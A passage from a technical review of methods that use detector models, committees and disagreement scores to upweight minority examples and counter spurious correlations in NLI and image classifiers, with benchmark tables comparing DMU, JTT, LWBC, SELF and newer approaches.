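A detector can flag only the examples it gets wrong, and a strong teacher already labels correctly many of the minority examples that the student needs. If BERT labels the deserted-pool pair correctly, the pair is not upsampled, however badly TinyBERT does on it. BERT gets 20 percent of SNLI-hard wrong and TinyBERT gets 43 percent wrong, so BERT must be right on more than half of the test pairs that TinyBERT gets wrong. The student has the most to learn from the teacher on these pairs, and a teacher detector misses all of them.

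This cannot be the whole explanation, because DMU also gained little when BERT was the student and its own errors were flagged. Another reason may be wrong labels, which probably make up a larger share of BERT's smaller flagged set. Suppose that 6.8 percent of SNLI's training labels are wrong, as in the part that Bowman and colleagues rechecked. Suppose also that both models flag all of these examples, and that each model errs on the rest as often as it does on the test set. Wrong labels would then make up about 44 percent of BERT's flagged set and 25 percent of TinyBERT's.

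Stacey and Rei's JTT result fits this account, though they did not report checking the labels of the flagged examples. JTT, which trains on the recorded labels of the examples the teacher got wrong, did worse than ordinary training. Duplicating the teacher's errors with its predictions as targets did not, so many of the recorded labels may be wrong or doubtful. The examples may instead be too difficult for a model with 4.4 million parameters.

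The teacher's predictions are also poor targets on these examples. When one model is both detector and teacher, it is wrong on every example it flags. The loss rule drops the flagged examples that the student predicts better than the teacher does, but six copies of each remaining example train the student towards a wrong label.

The version with eight teachers as detectors and one as the target partly tests this. Its flagged set includes pairs that the target teacher gets right and another teacher gets wrong, so some of the copies have good targets. This version gained only 0.27 points over the version with one teacher, so poor targets don't seem to explain most of the gap, unless the added pairs were few or mostly doubtful. A run that copied the pairs the student gets wrong but trained on the recorded labels would help show how much the targets matter.

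### The size of the flagged set

The two detectors also flag different amounts of data. If each made errors as often on the training set as on the test set, TinyBERT would flag about 22 percent of SNLI's training pairs and BERT about 9 percent. With six copies of each flagged pair, those pairs would make up about 63 percent of the training data for TinyBERT and 38 percent for BERT. Some of the student detector's advantage may therefore come from the larger amount of upsampling rather than from which examples it picks.

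A rough calculation suggests that the size of the flagged set does not fully explain why BERT, the teacher, was a worse detector than TinyBERT, the student. If both models had the same error rates on the training data as on the test set, duplicating the examples BERT gets wrong would raise the share of SNLI-hard pairs in the training data from 33 to 45 percent, compared with about 50 percent for TinyBERT. BERT would thus produce about 70 percent of TinyBERT's shift towards hard pairs, but it produced only 15 percent of TinyBERT's gain on SNLI-hard. BERT probably makes fewer errors on data it has trained on, so it would flag fewer examples than this calculation assumes. But even if its training error were half its test error, the share of hard pairs would rise to 40 percent, which is about 40 percent of TinyBERT's shift.

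Stacey and Rei do not report the sizes of the flagged sets or match them, so their experiments do not separate the effect of a set's size from the effect of its content. One could separate the two by making more copies of the pairs that BERT flags. By the same estimate, 16 copies of each would take up as much of the training data as six copies of each pair that TinyBERT flags. One could also randomly cut TinyBERT's flagged set to the size of BERT's.

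### Small models and small samples

Other researchers have made their detectors weak on purpose. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), Sanh, Wolf and colleagues also used a version of TinyBERT with about 4 million parameters, here to help train a full-size BERT on MNLI. They examined the 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got most confidently wrong. In 43 percent, it had wrongly predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation word, such as "Jon didn't say anything", which follows from a premise about Jon standing in silence. In another 43 percent, it had wrongly predicted entailment for a premise and hypothesis that shared at least five words. At least among its most confident errors, the small model mostly found examples on which two well-known shortcuts give the wrong answer.

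Sanh and colleagues used these errors in a product of experts instead of copying examples. They froze the small model and added its scores for the labels, $w$, to the main model's scores, $m$, before turning the sums into probabilities:

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(w + m)$$

Only the main model learns, and at test time it works alone. With two labels, let $w$ and $m$ be the scores in favour of the correct one. The training signal that the main model receives is then

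$$1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w+m)}}$$

If the main model is undecided ($m = 0$), the signal is 0.007 when the small model is confidently right ($w = 5$) and 0.993 when it is confidently wrong ($w = -5$). So the method gives more weight to the small model's errors without requiring a choice of cut-off or number of copies.

| Model or training | MNLI-matched | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
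| TinyBERT alone | 66.9 | 99.8 | 0.4 |
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 |
| BERT with TinyBERT as detector | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 |
| the same plus the ordinary loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 |
| BERT with a detector of 41 million parameters | 28 | 3 | 97 |

TinyBERT almost always follows the overlap shortcut. Using it as the detector doubled BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed examples in HANS, but lowered accuracy by 3 points on MNLI and 17 points on the entailed HANS examples. Adding the ordinary loss recovered most of the lost accuracy but removed about half of the gain on the non-entailed examples.

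With the much stronger detector in the last row, the main model reversed the shortcut, answered "non-entailment" to nearly everything in HANS, and lost most of its accuracy on MNLI. A stronger detector is confidently right on most examples, so the main model learns little from them and depends on the few that remain. DMU is less prone to this failure because unflagged examples still count once in training.

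A large model can also be a weak detector if it sees little data. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, trained BERT for three epochs on 2,000 random MNLI examples, about 0.5 percent of the training set, and applied it to the rest, which it could not have memorised. They then multiplied the loss on each example by

$$1 - p_b(y \mid x)$$

where $p_b$ is the detector's probability for the recorded label, the same quantity that Han and colleagues use for sampling. HANS accuracy rose from 61.5 to 68.6 percent. A detector that someone had built by hand to capture word overlap gave 69.2, so knowing the shortcut in advance brought little benefit.

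Utama and colleagues chose the sample size and the number of epochs without using HANS. They looked for a detector that was 60 to 70 percent accurate on unseen training examples and made more than 90 percent of its predictions with a confidence above 0.9. Ten detectors with different seeds and samples behaved similarly, with overall accuracies between 61 and 65 percent. Another detector failed to learn and guessed at random, but such a detector is easy to spot and discard.

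Their detector also learned more than one shortcut. It was more accurate on pairs that can be solved from word overlap alone and on pairs that can be solved from the hypothesis alone. Models trained with its help improved slightly on all four other NLI datasets tested, while models trained to counter only word overlap got worse on two of them. This is encouraging because Ravichander and colleagues found that removing one shortcut can strengthen another.

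### Training a detector to follow the shortcut

Weakness is useful in a detector only if it makes the detector rely on the spurious pattern. One can also train for that reliance directly. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, trained two networks side by side, a biased detector and the final model. The detector minimises the generalised cross-entropy loss, which pushes it towards easy patterns, as in Han and colleagues' method:

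$$\frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

where $p$ is its probability for the recorded label and $q$ is a number between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss, $-\log p$. The final model uses the ordinary loss, with a weight on each example based on its relative difficulty:

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

Here $\ell_B$ is the biased detector's ordinary loss on the example and $\ell_D$ is the final model's.

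Suppose the final model gives the correct label of a picture a probability of 0.5. The picture's weight is 0.81 if the detector gives that label 0.05, and 0.07 if the detector gives it 0.95. If both models give the recorded label 0.05, as they might when that label is wrong, the weight is 0.5. The formula therefore gives the highest weights to examples that the detector gets wrong and the final model can learn. DMU's loss rule likewise favours student errors on which the teacher does better.

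Nam and colleagues then trained the detector with the ordinary loss and changed nothing else. The table shows percent accuracy on balanced test sets after training on data with 1 percent minority examples. In the two photo datasets, each kind of object usually appears with one kind of image corruption.

| Dataset | No detector | Ordinary detector | Biased detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| coloured digits | 50.3 | 49.9 | 74.0 |
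| corrupted photographs, first set | 22.7 | 25.2 | 41.4 |
| corrupted photographs, second set | 20.7 | 22.9 | 41.3 |

Nearly all of the gain depended on the detector being biased. On the coloured digits, an ordinary network learned to recognise about half of the minority examples, while the biased one did little better than chance on them. The two detectors had the same architecture and data, so this is clearer evidence than the BERT and TinyBERT comparison that a more competent model can be a worse detector. However, the evidence comes from images with strong artificial patterns, not from text.

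### Filtering the detector's own training data

Even a detector trained with this loss learns something from the minority examples in its training data. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, remove such examples before training it. Their method, BiasEnsemble, has three steps:

1. Train five biased models from different random starting weights, for 1,000 steps each.
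2. Let each model vote on every training image. With $p_j$ for the probability that model $j$ gives to the recorded label, the vote is 1 if $p_j(y \mid x) \geq 0.99$ and 0 otherwise. Keep the image if at least three of the five votes are 1.
3. Train the detector on the images that remain, then use it to compute weights for all the images, including the removed ones.

Using several models helps because they rely on different parts of the same pattern. On face photographs where gender predicts age, one model relied mainly on the lips and another on the eyebrows.

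The next table gives accuracy on test sets without the spurious pattern, again after training with about 1 percent minority examples. All the methods build on *Learning from Failure*. The spurious feature in Dogs & Cats is the animal's colour. In BAR, a set of photographs of actions, it is the place where the action happens.

| Dataset | One detector | Average of five detectors | Filter with one model | Filter with five models |
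|---|---|---|---|---|
| coloured digits | 76.8 | 66.7 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| BFFHQ (age) | 69.2 | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.1 |
| Dogs & Cats | 71.7 | 71.9 | 77.0 | 81.5 |
| BAR | 70.2 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 73.4 |

Averaging five detectors made almost no difference on two datasets, helped slightly on BAR, and lost ten points on the coloured digits. Averaging doesn't stop each detector from learning from the minority examples. Filtering with five models was better on all four datasets. It beat filtering with one model by 1.7 to 4.5 points, so the ensemble helped much more here than in DMU.

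Lee and colleagues also separated size from content, though for the detector's training data and not for the flagged set. They used known groups to remove fixed shares of the majority and minority images, trained the detector on the rest, and measured the accuracy of the final model:

| Majority kept | Minority kept | Coloured digits | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.5 | 62.1 | 53.1 |
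| 100% | 20% | 81.6 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| 20% | 20% | 63.2 | 69.1 | 60.8 |

Cutting both groups to a fifth of their size, which kept the mixture the same, improved the final model by 5 to 8 points. This agrees with Utama and colleagues' finding that a small sample can produce a useful detector. Removing only minority images improved the final model by 17 to 26 points, so the mixture mattered more than the amount of data.

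Too much filtering removes majority images that the detector needs. On BFFHQ, a stricter vote removed 98 percent of the minority images but also 43 percent of the majority ones, and accuracy fell from 75.1 to 70.0 percent. Lee and colleagues write that this rule discards an image only if all five models vote against it. The numbers fit better with a rule that discards an image if any one model votes against it, which would make it similar to the any-error rule.

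*Echoes* (Hu, Tu and Sang, 2023) filters examples gradually during training. After each epoch, it halves the detector's weight on every example that the detector gets wrong, except in classes where it still makes many errors. These examples influence the detector less and less, so it does not go on to memorise them. The final model is trained with the inverse of these weights, rescaled so that all classes count equally. Before rescaling, an example that the detector got wrong in five epochs counts 32 times as much as one that it always got right.

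On face photographs in which both gender and age predicted whether a person was smiling, worst-group accuracy rose from 36.0 to 58.7 percent, while the average over groups fell from 76.0 to 69.5 percent. On pictures of cars with a misleading background and a misleading second object, worst-group accuracy rose from 19.2 to 48.5 percent and the average rose from 60.6 to 63.2 percent.

### When a detector is too weak

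A detector that has learned very little makes errors on majority and minority examples alike. Hu and colleagues observed that in the first epochs a detector misclassifies some majority examples, which produces many false alarms because the majority is so large.

The table uses published error rates to roughly compare detectors of different strengths. Pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong are hard, and the rest are easy. The last column estimates how much six copies of every flagged pair would raise the ratio of hard to easy pairs in the training data.

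| Detector | Errors on hard pairs | Errors on easy pairs | Ratio of hard to easy pairs multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on all of SNLI | 20% | 4% | 1.6 |
| TinyBERT, trained on all of SNLI | 43% | 11% | 2.0 |
| BERT, trained on 2,000 MNLI pairs | about 51% | about 26% | 1.6 |
| random guessing among three labels | 67% | 67% | 1.0 |

The medium-strength detector does best. BERT misses too many hard pairs, while the detector trained on 2,000 examples flags too many easy ones. The comparison mixes two datasets and assumes that errors on held-out pairs resemble errors on the training data. Utama and colleagues also used graded weights, which make better use of a weak detector than making the same number of copies of every misclassified example.

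Graded weights depend on the detector's confidence as well as its errors, so the detector's calibration affects them. In a calibrated model, about 90 percent of predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves that, with two labels, the final model's accuracy falls as the detector's calibration error grows beyond a threshold. In the paper's experiments, recalibrating detectors of known shortcuts improved results on NLI and fact verification.

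This seems to conflict with Utama and colleagues, who deliberately chose detectors that were far more confident than accurate. But their detectors were meant to capture unknown shortcuts, and less confident ones separated majority from minority examples poorly. Calibration hardly matters for DMU. Temperature scaling, one of the two recalibration methods that Xiong and colleagues used, divides all of a model's scores by the same number. This doesn't change the model's top label, so the model still gets the same examples wrong.

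How strong a detector should be also depends on the shortcut. In *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared detectors of several sizes in a product of experts with BERT as the main model. They trained each detector only on examples with one known shortcut, then tested the main model on examples where that shortcut suggests the wrong answer. Two of the shortcuts come from FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence, where a model can often guess the answer from the claim alone or the evidence alone. The third involves MNLI examples in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Accuracies are averages of three runs.

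| Detector | FEVER, claim alone | FEVER, evidence alone | MNLI, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 82.5 | 88.1 | 28.6 |
| simple classifier without BERT | 87.8 | 94.2 | 38.9 |
| smallest BERT | 86.9 | 96.0 | 45.3 |
| full-size BERT | 89.8 | 93.9 | 37.8 |

The full-size model was the best detector for the claim shortcut, and the smallest BERT was best for the other two. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but the results don't support always choosing the smallest model. An ensemble might therefore do better with detectors of different sizes than with eight of the same architecture, which is what DMU uses.

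Zhao and colleagues combined the best detector for each MNLI shortcut. This raised accuracy on HANS from 63.1 to 70.6 percent but lowered accuracy on MNLI-matched from 83.8 to 81.5 percent. They had to know the shortcuts in advance, and adding a detector for negation sometimes lowered accuracy on HANS, which has no negated hypotheses.

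## What do committees and disagreement achieve where the groups are known?

SNLI's training pairs have no labels for the shortcuts they contain, so Stacey and Rei could judge their flagged sets only by how well the final student performed. In Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, every example has labels for both the class and the spurious feature. Researchers can hide the group labels from a detector, then use them to count how many of the flagged examples belong to the minority.

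Counting the flagged examples by group can show a weakness that overall precision and recall hide. Kumar's blurring test on Waterbirds flagged 70.7 percent of the landbirds on water and 69.6 percent of the waterbirds on land, compared with 7.3 and 3.5 percent of the two majority groups. JTT's detector flagged 88 percent of the waterbirds on land but only about 38 percent of the landbirds on water, because many of its errors reflected the shortage of waterbirds.

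A formula shows what precision to expect. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) considers a detector that follows the spurious feature except in a small share $\epsilon$ of cases. Such a detector misclassifies a share $\epsilon$ of the majority and $1-\epsilon$ of the minority. If the minority is a share $s$ of the data, Bayes' theorem gives a precision of

$$\frac{s(1-\epsilon)}{s(1-\epsilon) + (1-s)\epsilon}$$

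This is one half when $\epsilon = s$. Blond men make up 0.85 percent of CelebA's training images, so a detector's error rate on the other images must fall below 0.85 percent before most of its errors are blond men. JTT's detector had a precision of 9.4 percent on CelebA.

### A committee of small classifiers

Kim and colleagues designed *learning with a biased committee* (LWBC) to depend less on any single detector. They measured how a detector's precision changes with its learning rate and random seed, and also compared pairs of CelebA detectors with different starting weights. The detectors in a pair gave different answers for some blond men, so the seed partly determines which minority examples receive extra weight.

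LWBC works as follows:

1. Train an image network without class labels, by teaching it to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. Then freeze it. This frozen network is the *backbone*.
2. Draw 30 to 40 random subsets of the training data and train a small classifier on each, using the backbone's representations as input. These classifiers are the committee.
3. Train the main classifier on all the data, with a weight on each example that depends on how many committee members get it right.
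4. Meanwhile, train each member to match the main classifier's predictions on images outside its own subset.

The subsets are tiny. On CelebA each has 300 images, which on average include 42 blond women and two or three blond men, so most members will link blond hair to women. If $c(x)$ is the share of members that classify example $x$ correctly, its weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{c(x) + 0.02}$$

For a committee of 40, this gives:

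| Members that are right | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 22 |
| 4 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 39 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 0.98 |

The weight falls by more than half as soon as one member gets the example right, and an example that 60 percent of the members get wrong has a weight of just 2.4. An example that only one member gets wrong counts hardly more than one that all members get right, whereas the any-error rule in DMU would copy it six times. LWBC therefore comes close to flagging only unanimous errors. That keeps false alarms down, but it works only if the members fail together on minority examples.

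The fourth step lets the weights change during training. Once the main classifier classifies a particular blond man correctly, the members learn to do so too, and his weight falls. Training then emphasises the examples that the main classifier still gets wrong.

To check the weights against the known groups, Kim and colleagues used a measure called *enrichment*, the minority's share of the total weight divided by its share of the examples:

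$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{minority}} w_i \,\big/\, \sum_i w_i}{n_{\text{minority}} \,/\, N}$$

Equal weights give an enrichment of 1. The precision and recall of JTT's detector on CelebA, combined with its 50 copies of each flagged image, imply an enrichment of about 9 for blond men. When Kim and colleagues gave a single detector and a committee the same maximum weight, the committee's enrichment was clearly higher.

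### How much the committee contributes

The next table shows worst-group accuracy on CelebA in percent, with the standard deviation over runs. All rows use the same frozen backbone.

| Detectors | Training data for each | Feedback from main classifier | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary training) | – | – | 38.5 ± 4.1 |
| one, used as in JTT | all | no | 57.7 ± 11.5 |
| one | all | no | 64.1 ± 2.4 |
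| one | random subset | no | 72.7 ± 11.7 |
| one | random subset | yes | 77.9 ± 3.1 |
| 40 | all | no | 78.0 ± 4.3 |
| 40 | random subset | no | 81.3 ± 2.3 |
| 40 | random subset | yes | 85.5 ± 1.4 |

The full method gains 47 points over ordinary training. A single detector that trains on a small subset and receives feedback gains 39 of those points, and increasing the number of detectors to 40 adds another 7.6. Adding detectors helped far less in DMU, where going from one to eight added half a point on SNLI-hard. The committee also makes the result more reliable. Without feedback, the standard deviation falls from 11.7 points with one subset-trained detector to 2.3 with 40. Worst-group accuracy stopped improving at around 40 members.

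Kim and colleagues used accuracy on minority examples in the validation data to choose the settings for CelebA, including the committee's size and the stopping point. LWBC therefore needs group labels for tuning, as JTT does.

The full method also depends heavily on the backbone. It reached only 61.1 percent with a backbone trained on CelebA's hair-colour labels, and the standard deviation was 24.4 points, so some runs must have scored far lower. With a backbone trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, it reached 76.6 percent. Features learned from biased labels probably carry the bias, and small classifiers on top of a frozen network cannot change those features.

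On the datasets other than CelebA, most of the improvement comes from the backbone alone:

| Test | Ordinary training of a whole network | Ordinary classifier on the frozen backbone | LWBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, hair colour, worst group | 47.2 | 38.5 | 85.5 |
| CelebA, heavy make-up, minority examples | 33.8 | 39.5 | 51.3 |
| ImageNet-9, balanced over textures | 88.8 | 93.2 | 93.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9 | 34.2 | 36.0 |
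| BAR, minority examples | 35.3 | 60.9 | 62.0 |
| NICO | 42.6 | 52.2 | 52.8 |

The first figure for hair colour comes from a larger network. ImageNet-9 sorts photographs into nine broad classes, with texture as the spurious feature. ImageNet-A contains photographs that an earlier network misclassified, and NICO shows animals in familiar and unfamiliar surroundings. The committee gained nothing on ImageNet-9 and less than two points each on ImageNet-A, BAR and NICO. Kim and colleagues stress large improvements over earlier methods on BAR and NICO, but an ordinary classifier on their backbone already beats those methods.

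The gain from a committee can be small even when minority examples are very rare. They make up about 1 percent of the training images in BAR, similar to the share of blond men in CelebA, and the gain on BAR was only 1.2 points. On the make-up task the gain was 11.8 points, but accuracy on minority examples ended up close to chance, and accuracy on majority examples fell from 93.0 to 86.4 percent.

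### A biased council for medical images

Heavy weights on the minority carry a risk of their own. Suppose that most pneumonia X-rays in a training set come from one hospital and most healthy ones from another. A model that concentrates on the exceptions can learn the hospital shortcut in reverse. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council*, raise this objection to LWBC and similar methods. They train a "council" of classifiers on random subsets, using the generalised cross-entropy loss to push them towards easy patterns, and average their probabilities. A second model learns to agree with the council where it is right and to disagree where it is wrong. If the council gives the recorded label a probability $p$ and the second model gives it $\tilde p$, the second model's loss is

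$$-\,p\log \tilde p \;-\; \lambda(1-p)\log\bigl(\tilde p(1-p) + p(1-\tilde p)\bigr)$$

The formula becomes upweighting when the council is confident. At $p = 1$ it equals the ordinary loss, and at $p = 0$ it equals the ordinary loss multiplied by $\lambda$. The method may therefore be closer to weighted training than Luo and colleagues' objection suggests, and they did not test it against LWBC. They set $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 300 and used 2 to 128 classifiers, depending on the dataset.

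The scores here are areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. When 99 percent of the pneumonia training set followed the hospital pattern, ordinary training scored 4.9 percent on minority examples, so it nearly always ranked the healthy patient above the ill one. The council method raised the minority score to 81.2 percent but lowered the majority score from 99.0 to 75.1 percent. Averaged over seven scenarios, overall AUC was 73.8 percent for ordinary training, 76.1 for JTT and 80.4 for the council method. The milder scenarios left less room for improvement. In one where gender predicted a collapsed lung in eight out of nine training images, the council method scored 83.6 percent and ordinary training 83.8.

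### Choosing examples by disagreement

LWBC's detectors learn from labels and flag errors. LaBonte and colleagues tested whether disagreement, which needs no labels, works as well. They start with a trained classifier and change only its last layer, as in *deep feature reweighting* (DFR). DFR assumes that an ordinarily trained network represents both the bird and the background, and that its errors come mainly from a last layer that gives the background too much weight. Retraining that layer on held-out examples, with equal weight for every group, can correct this, but it requires someone to label the groups.

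*Selective last-layer finetuning* (SELF) avoids this by flagging held-out examples automatically. It scores each one, takes the 20, 100 or 500 with the highest scores, and fine-tunes the last layer on them while sampling all classes equally. There are four ways to compute the score:

- *misclassification*: the fully trained model's loss on the example
- *early-stop misclassification*: the loss of a version saved earlier in training
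- *dropout disagreement*: the divergence between the model's predictions with and without dropout in the last layer
- *early-stop disagreement*: the divergence between the fully trained model and the earlier version

*Dropout Disagreement*, an earlier workshop paper by LaBonte, Kumar and Muthukumar, used the third score alone. The method reached 95 percent of DFR's performance on Waterbirds and CelebA with up to 7.5 times fewer class labels, since only the selected examples needed them.

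LaBonte and colleagues also prove that disagreement should be higher on minority examples, under simplifying assumptions. Each of two models computes a score

$$\alpha\,\phi_{\text{core}}(x) + \beta\,\phi_{\text{sp}}(x) + \text{other features}$$

where $\phi_{\text{core}}$ is the core feature, whose sign always gives the correct label, and $\phi_{\text{sp}}$ is the spurious one. The models share all their features and differ only in the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, whose sum is the same for both. A model that relies more on the spurious feature therefore relies less on the core feature by the same amount. The difference between the two models' predicted probabilities is then proportional to

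$$|\beta_1 - \beta_2|\;|\phi_{\text{core}}(x) - \phi_{\text{sp}}(x)|$$

The second factor is the difference between the two features, which partly cancel on a majority example because they have the same sign, but add up on a minority example because their signs are opposite. If the core feature has size 1 and the spurious feature 0.8, the factor is 0.2 for the majority example and 1.8 for the minority one. Moving weight from the bird to the background therefore changes the model's output little when both indicate a waterbird, but a lot when they indicate different kinds of bird.

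The result holds whichever of the two models relies more on the spurious feature, an advantage over JTT, whose detector must be the more biased model. But the theorem compares only pairs of examples whose features have the same sizes. A majority example with a core feature of 3 and a spurious feature of 0.5 has a factor of 2.5 and would rank above the minority example. The theorem also assumes that every label is correct, and it measures disagreement by the difference in probabilities. The experiments instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gave 83.9 percent worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 72.9 percent for the difference in probabilities.

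### What random selection shows

LaBonte and colleagues ran SELF on randomly chosen held-out examples as a control, which most work on flagging lacks. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, and the averages in the last column are calculated from the other four.

| Last-layer training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary training with balanced classes) | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 69.9 |
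| all held-out examples, balanced classes | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 | 77.9 |
| SELF, random | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 | 79.2 |
| SELF, misclassification | 92.6 | 83.0 | 62.7 | 72.2 | 77.6 |
| SELF, early-stop misclassification | 92.2 | 80.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 | 77.9 |
| SELF, dropout disagreement | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.9 | 68.7 | 79.2 |
| SELF, early-stop disagreement | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 | 81.7 |
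| DFR, with group labels | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 | 83.0 |

When the last layer is trained without group labels, selecting examples by early-stop disagreement gives the best average, 2.5 points above random selection. Selecting by either misclassification score gives a worse average than random selection.

On CivilComments, selecting comments by disagreement gave a worst-group accuracy of 79.1 percent, compared with 62.7 percent for misclassification and 80.5 percent for random selection. Disagreement therefore avoided the harm that misclassification did, but it did not find especially useful comments. The improvement over ordinary training came from balancing the classes on data that the network had not seen. Training the last layer on all the held-out comments gave 57.6 percent without balancing and 80.4 percent with it. Holding back 5 percent of the training data for a balanced last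 layer raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2 to 80.7 percent, with no flagging and no extra labels.

CivilComments may also be a poor test of finding minority examples. Its worst group is toxic comments that mention an identity, but this group fits the spurious pattern, since 16 percent of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8 percent of the others. The group is probably difficult because only 11 percent of all comments are toxic, which class balancing directly addresses.

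On Waterbirds, the held-out images already include as many minority as majority examples, which leaves a detector little to improve. On CelebA, random selection achieved most of the gain, although its results varied much more between runs than those of dropout disagreement (a standard deviation of 6.4 points against 1.6). The selection method clearly mattered only on MultiNLI, where the classes are balanced from the start. Random selection scored 4 points below ordinary training there, and selection by misclassification scored 3 points above it.

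The known groups also show what each score selected. The figures are the worst groups' percentage of the selected examples:

| Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all held-out examples | 50 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| misclassification | 45 | 25 | 51 | 4 |
| early-stop misclassification | 45 | 7 | 37 | 20 |
| dropout disagreement | 55 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| early-stop disagreement | 67 | 2 | 24 | 4 |

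Selecting more examples from the worst group did not necessarily help that group. On CivilComments, selecting misclassified examples raised the group's share from 7 to 51 percent but gave the lowest accuracy of any selection method. On CelebA, early-stop disagreement selected hardly more blond men than chance would, but it did about as well as misclassification, which selected twelve times as many.

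One reason may be that the last layer cannot learn the examples with the highest losses. After fine-tuning on the comments chosen by misclassification, the model classified 0.4 percent of them correctly, compared with 58 percent of those chosen by early-stop disagreement. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that fitting such examples requires changing the network's features, as JTT and DMU do but SELF does not. This does not explain the MultiNLI result, where the model also got almost none of the misclassified pairs right but its worst-group accuracy improved.

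The MultiNLI ranking is uncertain. The appendix that lists the shares above also reports accuracies of 65 percent for misclassification and 71 percent for early-stop disagreement, the reverse of their order in the main results. For dropout disagreement on CivilComments, the appendix reports 79 percent and the main results report 69.9 percent. Differences of a few points between the scoring methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

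SELF's own settings depend on group labels, because LaBonte and colleagues chose theRewritten combination with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half of the validation data. They searched over three set sizes, three learning rates and, for three of the four scores, three checkpoints or dropout rates. They also tuned random selection, but used fixed settings when retraining on all the held-out examples. This difference may partly explain why a few hundred random images gave better results than the whole held-out set on CelebA. The average accuracy of early-stop disagreement was 2.7 points below that of ordinary training on CelebA and 4.3 points below on CivilComments.

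SELF's results held up with only 1 percent of the group labels for choosing settings, which is 99 images on CelebA and six on Waterbirds. But on Waterbirds almost any selection works, so a poor choice of settings does little harm. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives a reason for caution about using so few labels. Its validation sets had only two examples per minority group, and some methods did better with estimated group labels than with the true ones, most likely because so few examples made the choice of model unreliable.

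### Newer methods with several models

*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) uses an ensemble to make predictions rather than to flag training examples. The method freezes an ordinarily trained network and replaces its last layer with 15 classifiers, each of which stores one learned point per class and favours the class whose point is nearest. The classifiers train one after another on different random, class-balanced parts of the validation data, with a penalty on points that resemble those of earlier classifiers. At test time, the ensemble averages their probabilities.

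Both sources of variety matter. When all members trained on the same data, adding more of them soon stopped helping. Training them on random subsets worked better, and adding the penalty worked best. But the number of members accounts for less than half of the gain over ordinary training. Compared with a single member, five members raised worst-group accuracy by a relative 2.4 percent, and 15 raised it by a relative 3.7 percent, or about three points at an accuracy of 80 percent. Forty did no better than 15.

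Two recent methods reach similar scores with one model. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides each class by whether an example's representation is closer to the average of its own class or of another, which in effect flags the errors of a very simple classifier. It uses the two parts to estimate which features are spurious, suppresses those features, and retrains the last layer on equal numbers of examples drawn from both parts. The correction takes seconds once the network is trained. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also compares each example with the class averages, and uses the comparison to score it. It trains the network to do equally well on the low-scoring and high-scoring halves of the training data, then retrains the last layer on validation data with group labels.

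| Method | Models that flag or predict | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (LWBC) | 40 | no | – | 85.5 | – | – |
| LaBonte and colleagues (early-stop disagreement) | 2 | no | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| To and colleagues | 15 | no | 94.1 | 84.6 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Li and colleagues | 1 | no | 91.1 | 84.3 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
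| To and colleagues | 15 | last layer | 94.1 | 90.3 | 70.8 | 75.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | last layer | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 | – |

The multi-model methods lead by at most a small margin on the image benchmarks, and they don't lead on text. On MultiNLI without group labels, Li and colleagues' single model scores about two points higher than both. The scores in the CivilComments column are hard to compare because papers define the groups differently. To and colleagues started from a network that already scored 69.4 percent on CivilComments, and without group labels their ensemble scored half a point lower.

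Wang and colleagues report an average of 87.0 percent over their three benchmarks, 3.1 points above the best earlier method they compared against. They did not include the ensemble of To and colleagues, which averages 85.1 percent on the same benchmarks with group labels for the last layer. That ensemble scores a point higher than Wang and colleagues' method on both image sets, and its average is lower only because of its result on CivilComments.

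In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues computed the split either from the network they were training or from a separate, frozen reference model that served as a detector. Before they retrained the last layer, worst-group accuracy was 78.9 percent with the network's own split and 69.0 percent with the reference model's. After they retrained it with group labels, worst-group accuracy was 90.3 and 90.6 percent, respectively.

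## Does the approach help when large language models are fine-tuned?

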